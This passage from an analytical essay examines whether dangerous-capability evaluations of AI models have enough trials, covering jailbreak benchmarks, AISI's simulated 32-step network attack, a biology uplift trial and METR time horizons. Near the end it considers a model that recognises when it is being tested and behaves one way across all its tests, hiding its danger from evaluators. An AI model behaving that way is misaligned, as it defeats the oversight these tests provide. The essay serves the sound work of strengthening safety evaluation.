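Kaur also compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but they may still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

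The paper is a single-author preprint, but its binomial arithmetic is easy to check, so the finding about sample size doesn't depend on the author's authority. The assumed harm rates are easier to dispute.

Developers' own reports often omit information a reader would need to repeat the analysis. In a preliminary review of nine such reports, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful cases and trials. None of the reports described how strongly the trials were correlated.

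Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 shows why it matters whether an evaluation counts prompts or responses. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't say how many of those were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the number could be from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of responses. A claim about deployment needs the rate per response, because users receive responses.

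Bukkapatnam and Karuturi examined published claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and report that several widely cited ones are "statistically underpowered at the thresholds implied by their accompanying policy claims". This is a workshop paper, and its abstract doesn't name the evaluations. The finding also depends on the thresholds that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi inferred, since 59 clean trials are enough for a 5% threshold but far too few for 1%. A developer could reply that it had a higher threshold in mind, but that would weaken its safety claim.

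OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) contains a negative result that readers can check, because anyone can download the two models it covers. OpenAI tested models on five simulated networks of light or medium difficulty. Without hints, all current models scored 0%, even when one success in 12 attempts would have counted as solving a network.

Twelve failures on each of five networks make 60 failed attempts, which would put the success rate below 4.9% if the attempts were independent. But a claim about networks in general rests on only five networks, so up to 45% of comparable ones could be solvable within 12 attempts. The result also doesn't show whether the test would detect a capable model, because no current model had solved any of the networks to provide a positive control. OpenAI did report results with hints, which help show whether a model can do part of the work.

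### A network attack in 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published one of the clearest tests of whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

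For 3 completions in 10 attempts, the exact two-sided 95% interval is about 7% to 65%. Even an interval this wide supports some conclusions. One genuine completion is enough to show that the model can do the task. The one-sided 95% lower bound is 8.7%, so a developer with a danger threshold of 5% on this network could say with 95% confidence that the model's success rate was above it.

The results for earlier models are harder to use. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex each had only five runs at the full budget of 100 million tokens, and no run was completed. A model with a true completion rate of 30%, the rate observed for Mythos Preview, would fail all five runs 17% of the time. At 95% confidence, five failures rule out only completion rates above 45%. AISI also ran these models 10 or 15 times with a tenth of the budget, but those runs can't make up for the small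 number at full budget, because models kept making progress as the budget grew.

Completions alone don't show that Mythos Preview, which finished three of its ten runs, was better than Opus 4.6, which finished none of its ten. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large in Mythos Preview's favor would arise by chance about one time in ten. The evidence is much stronger against earlier models as a group. Six of them had a combined 40 full-budget runs without a completion. If all 50 runs had come from equally capable models, the three completions would all have fallen among Mythos Preview's ten only 0.6% of the time. Mythos Preview also completed more steps on average than Opus 4.6, 22 compared with 16.

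AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts in a later test, double the earlier checkpoint's rate. The difference could be due to chance, since Fisher's exact test gives a probability of 0.37 for a difference at least this large between two equally capable checkpoints. Distinguishing a 30% rate from a 60% rate with 80% power would take between 40 and 50 runs of each checkpoint.

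Other results make it more likely that the improvement was real. The newer checkpoint also finished AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished it before. The research organisation Epoch AI describes the newer checkpoint as much stronger than the early one, which was close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. A gate that had tested only the early checkpoint would have provided little evidence about the one that Anthropic's partners received.

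In the first Cooling Tower result, the early checkpoint failed to complete the network, which includes operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. AISI was careful not to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. A reader who saw only the score would probably have wrongly drawn that conclusion.

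Repeated runs on two networks are weak evidence of how results vary from one network to another. The networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes them easier than many real targets. But Mythos Preview was still improving at the budget limit, so the test may understate what a better-funded attacker could do. Within these limits, AISI concludes that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once it has network access. AISI says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

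### The 2026 biology trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, answers more of the six questions than most evaluations do. Its claim is about novices. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models of the time. Each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

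The researchers registered the trial before it began, which addresses concerns about the stopping rule. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model, which removes much of the risk of biased grading. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%).

Those counts are too small to detect a modest effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. With a starting rate of 6.6%, a one-sided Fisher's exact test has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if language models raise completion to about 21%, a little more than three times the starting rate. For the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, completion would have to reach about 27%, or four times the starting rate.

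The researchers' own power figures are somewhat more favourable but lead to the same conclusion. They estimated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion (to a rate of about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%).

Whether the trial could rule out danger therefore depends on how large an uplift would be dangerous. The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. For these novices and models, the trial was large enough to rule out a fivefold uplift, the smallest effect of concern in Vaccaro and colleagues' example. It doesn't rule out a doubling of the number of people who can finish the work. "No significant difference" describes the result whichever threshold applies, so a developer should name the threshold.

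#### The estimate of 1.4

Because so few people finished, the researchers later fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks in the study, including two outside the core sequence. This gave a more worrying estimate, that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit happens to match that of the simpler ratio.

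The estimate is above 1, even though the ratio for the core sequence is below 1, because people with language models succeeded more often on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, for instance, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without. Under the hierarchical model's assumptions, the chance of some benefit is 85.5%. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true ratio is above 2 is about one in seven.

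This is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, because the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished. It also covers single tasks rather than a complete project. But it is a better guide than knowing only that the difference was not significant, and partial progress supports it, since people with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

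Sensitivity is the trial's weak point as a safety gate. The models had no safety classifiers to block answers, which helped reveal their abilities. But 40% of participants with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences when participants asked for help with cloning. Trained users with better tools might have done more. The researchers say that their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, and that newer specialist systems make fewer such errors. A developer therefore can't use the result to clear a later model.

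### Too few long tasks

The testing organisation METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks the model is predicted to complete half the time. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) told readers to take this range literally, writing "we mean those error bars".

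The main cause was a shortage of long tasks. In late January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, out of 228. The estimate for Opus 4.5 became 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. The upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the duration of the rest, so the task lengths are also somewhat uncertain.

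Suppose a developer had decided to stop scaling once a model reached a horizon of eight hours. The January estimate for Opus 4.5 is below that limit, but its interval extends well above it. A developer who presumes a model is dangerous until tests show otherwise would have to stop.

Running the same tasks more often would help only a little. METR runs each task six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the tasks with mixed results, the correlation between runs of the same task is about two-thirds, and six runs provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent trials. With that correlation, 186 runs on the 31 long tasks would provide about as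 much evidence as 43 independent trials.

In March, METR (2026) judged that the choice of tasks often leaves measurements uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and noted that none of the roughly 230 tasks takes longer than 30 hours. METR also corrected a mistake in its method that month, so the January figures are out of date. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

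AISI has the same difficulty with its shorter cyber tasks, only six of which take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, but six successes in six tasks are compatible with a success rate as low as 61% on tasks of that kind. AISI would need successes on 14 different tasks, with no failures, to show that the rate was above 80%. A test on which a model completes every task also sets no upper limit on what the model could do with longer tasks.

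METR replaced its suite in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. A gate that relied on the January suite couldn't have tested for this ability because the suite had no tasks that long.

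One new task asked models to design evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The strength of this evidence depends on how many designs they scored. If they scored ten independent designs and found none useful, that would still be compatible with a success rate of 26%.

### Whether several kinds of evidence make up for small tests

Developers can reply to criticism of any one test that they base their decisions on several tests and expert judgement. Google DeepMind has good reasons to work this way. Shah and colleagues explain that capability thresholds can be abstract, and that nobody can run an experiment to see whether an amateur would succeed in building a biological weapon. Evaluators therefore have to combine proxies such as knowledge tests and studies of people working with a model.

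The reply is strongest when the tests fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose each of three tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if a flaw common to all the tests, such as poor elicitation, has a chance s of hiding the danger from every one of them, then

chance that every test misses = s + (1 − s) × q₁ × q₂ × q₃,

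where each q is the chance that one test misses the danger for reasons of its own. The table keeps each test's overall chance of a miss at 20%, and assumes that s is 10% in the last column.

| Number of tests | All miss, independent errors | All miss, 10% chance of a common flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

If acceptable models always pass, passing three tests with independent errors multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 125. With the common flaw, the factor is about 10, and further tests add almost nothing.

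Kaur makes a similar argument about a model that recognises when it is being tested. If the model chooses one way of behaving for all its tests, the combined results can't provide more information about how dangerous it is than that choice does. Kaur hasn't worked out how to combine different kinds of evidence, and doubts that a simple limit on each source would work in real safety cases. The warning about common causes doesn't depend on having such a method.

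Combining sources therefore helps to rule out chance as an explanation, but it does little to correct an error that all the sources share. Ten runs of each of the two Mythos Preview checkpoints on one network were too few to establish a difference between them. The newer checkpoint also did better on a second network and on other benchmarks, however, and chance is unlikely to have favoured it every time. But if every tester had used too small a token budget, agreement among their results would not have revealed the problem.

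Language models outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, yet in a laboratory trial, novices who used them rarely finished the work. The benchmarks leave out hands-on skill, while success in the trial depended on novices asking good questions and spotting bad answers. Developers can learn more by investigating what held the novices back than by weighing the two results against each other. If better instructions or a better interface would help novices finish the work, the trial offers only temporary reassurance.

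#### What expert judgement adds

Experts add evidence when they examine something the score leaves out, as AISI's staff did when they looked at where the model got stuck in Cooling Tower. If experts only review the scores and find them reassuring, a developer who treats their opinion as further evidence is counting the same result twice.

Expert forecasts need checking as well. Before the biology trial, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted completion rates of 12% without language models and 27% with them, but this more than twofold benefit didn't appear. A forecast about AI research was too low. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up the work by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In its November study of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about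 twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

These two examples give a developer reason not to assume that expert opinion errs on the side of caution. Two examples are too few to establish a track record, though, and Greenblatt's forecast may not have been far off, since the upper end of his range meets the lower end of METR's interval. The developer should record the experts' predictions before each test and publish how they turned out.

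A gate also needs more evidence the closer the model is to danger. AISI considers capability tests, together with reasons to trust them, a good argument for systems with low enough capabilities, but says confidence should fall as results approach the threshold. Clymer and colleagues similarly treat such arguments as conservative only when the developer shows a large margin of safety. If a model fails even the easy parts of a task, several imperfect tests may be enough, because a flaw they share would have to hide a lot of ability. But a small flaw could hide the ability to finish the whole task in a model that already completes 22 of 32 steps on average.

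A developer that relies on several sources of evidence should therefore state the most likely way each could miss a dangerous model. If that reason is the same for every source, such as weak elicitation or a model that recognises tests, the developer should next use a method that doesn't share the weakness.
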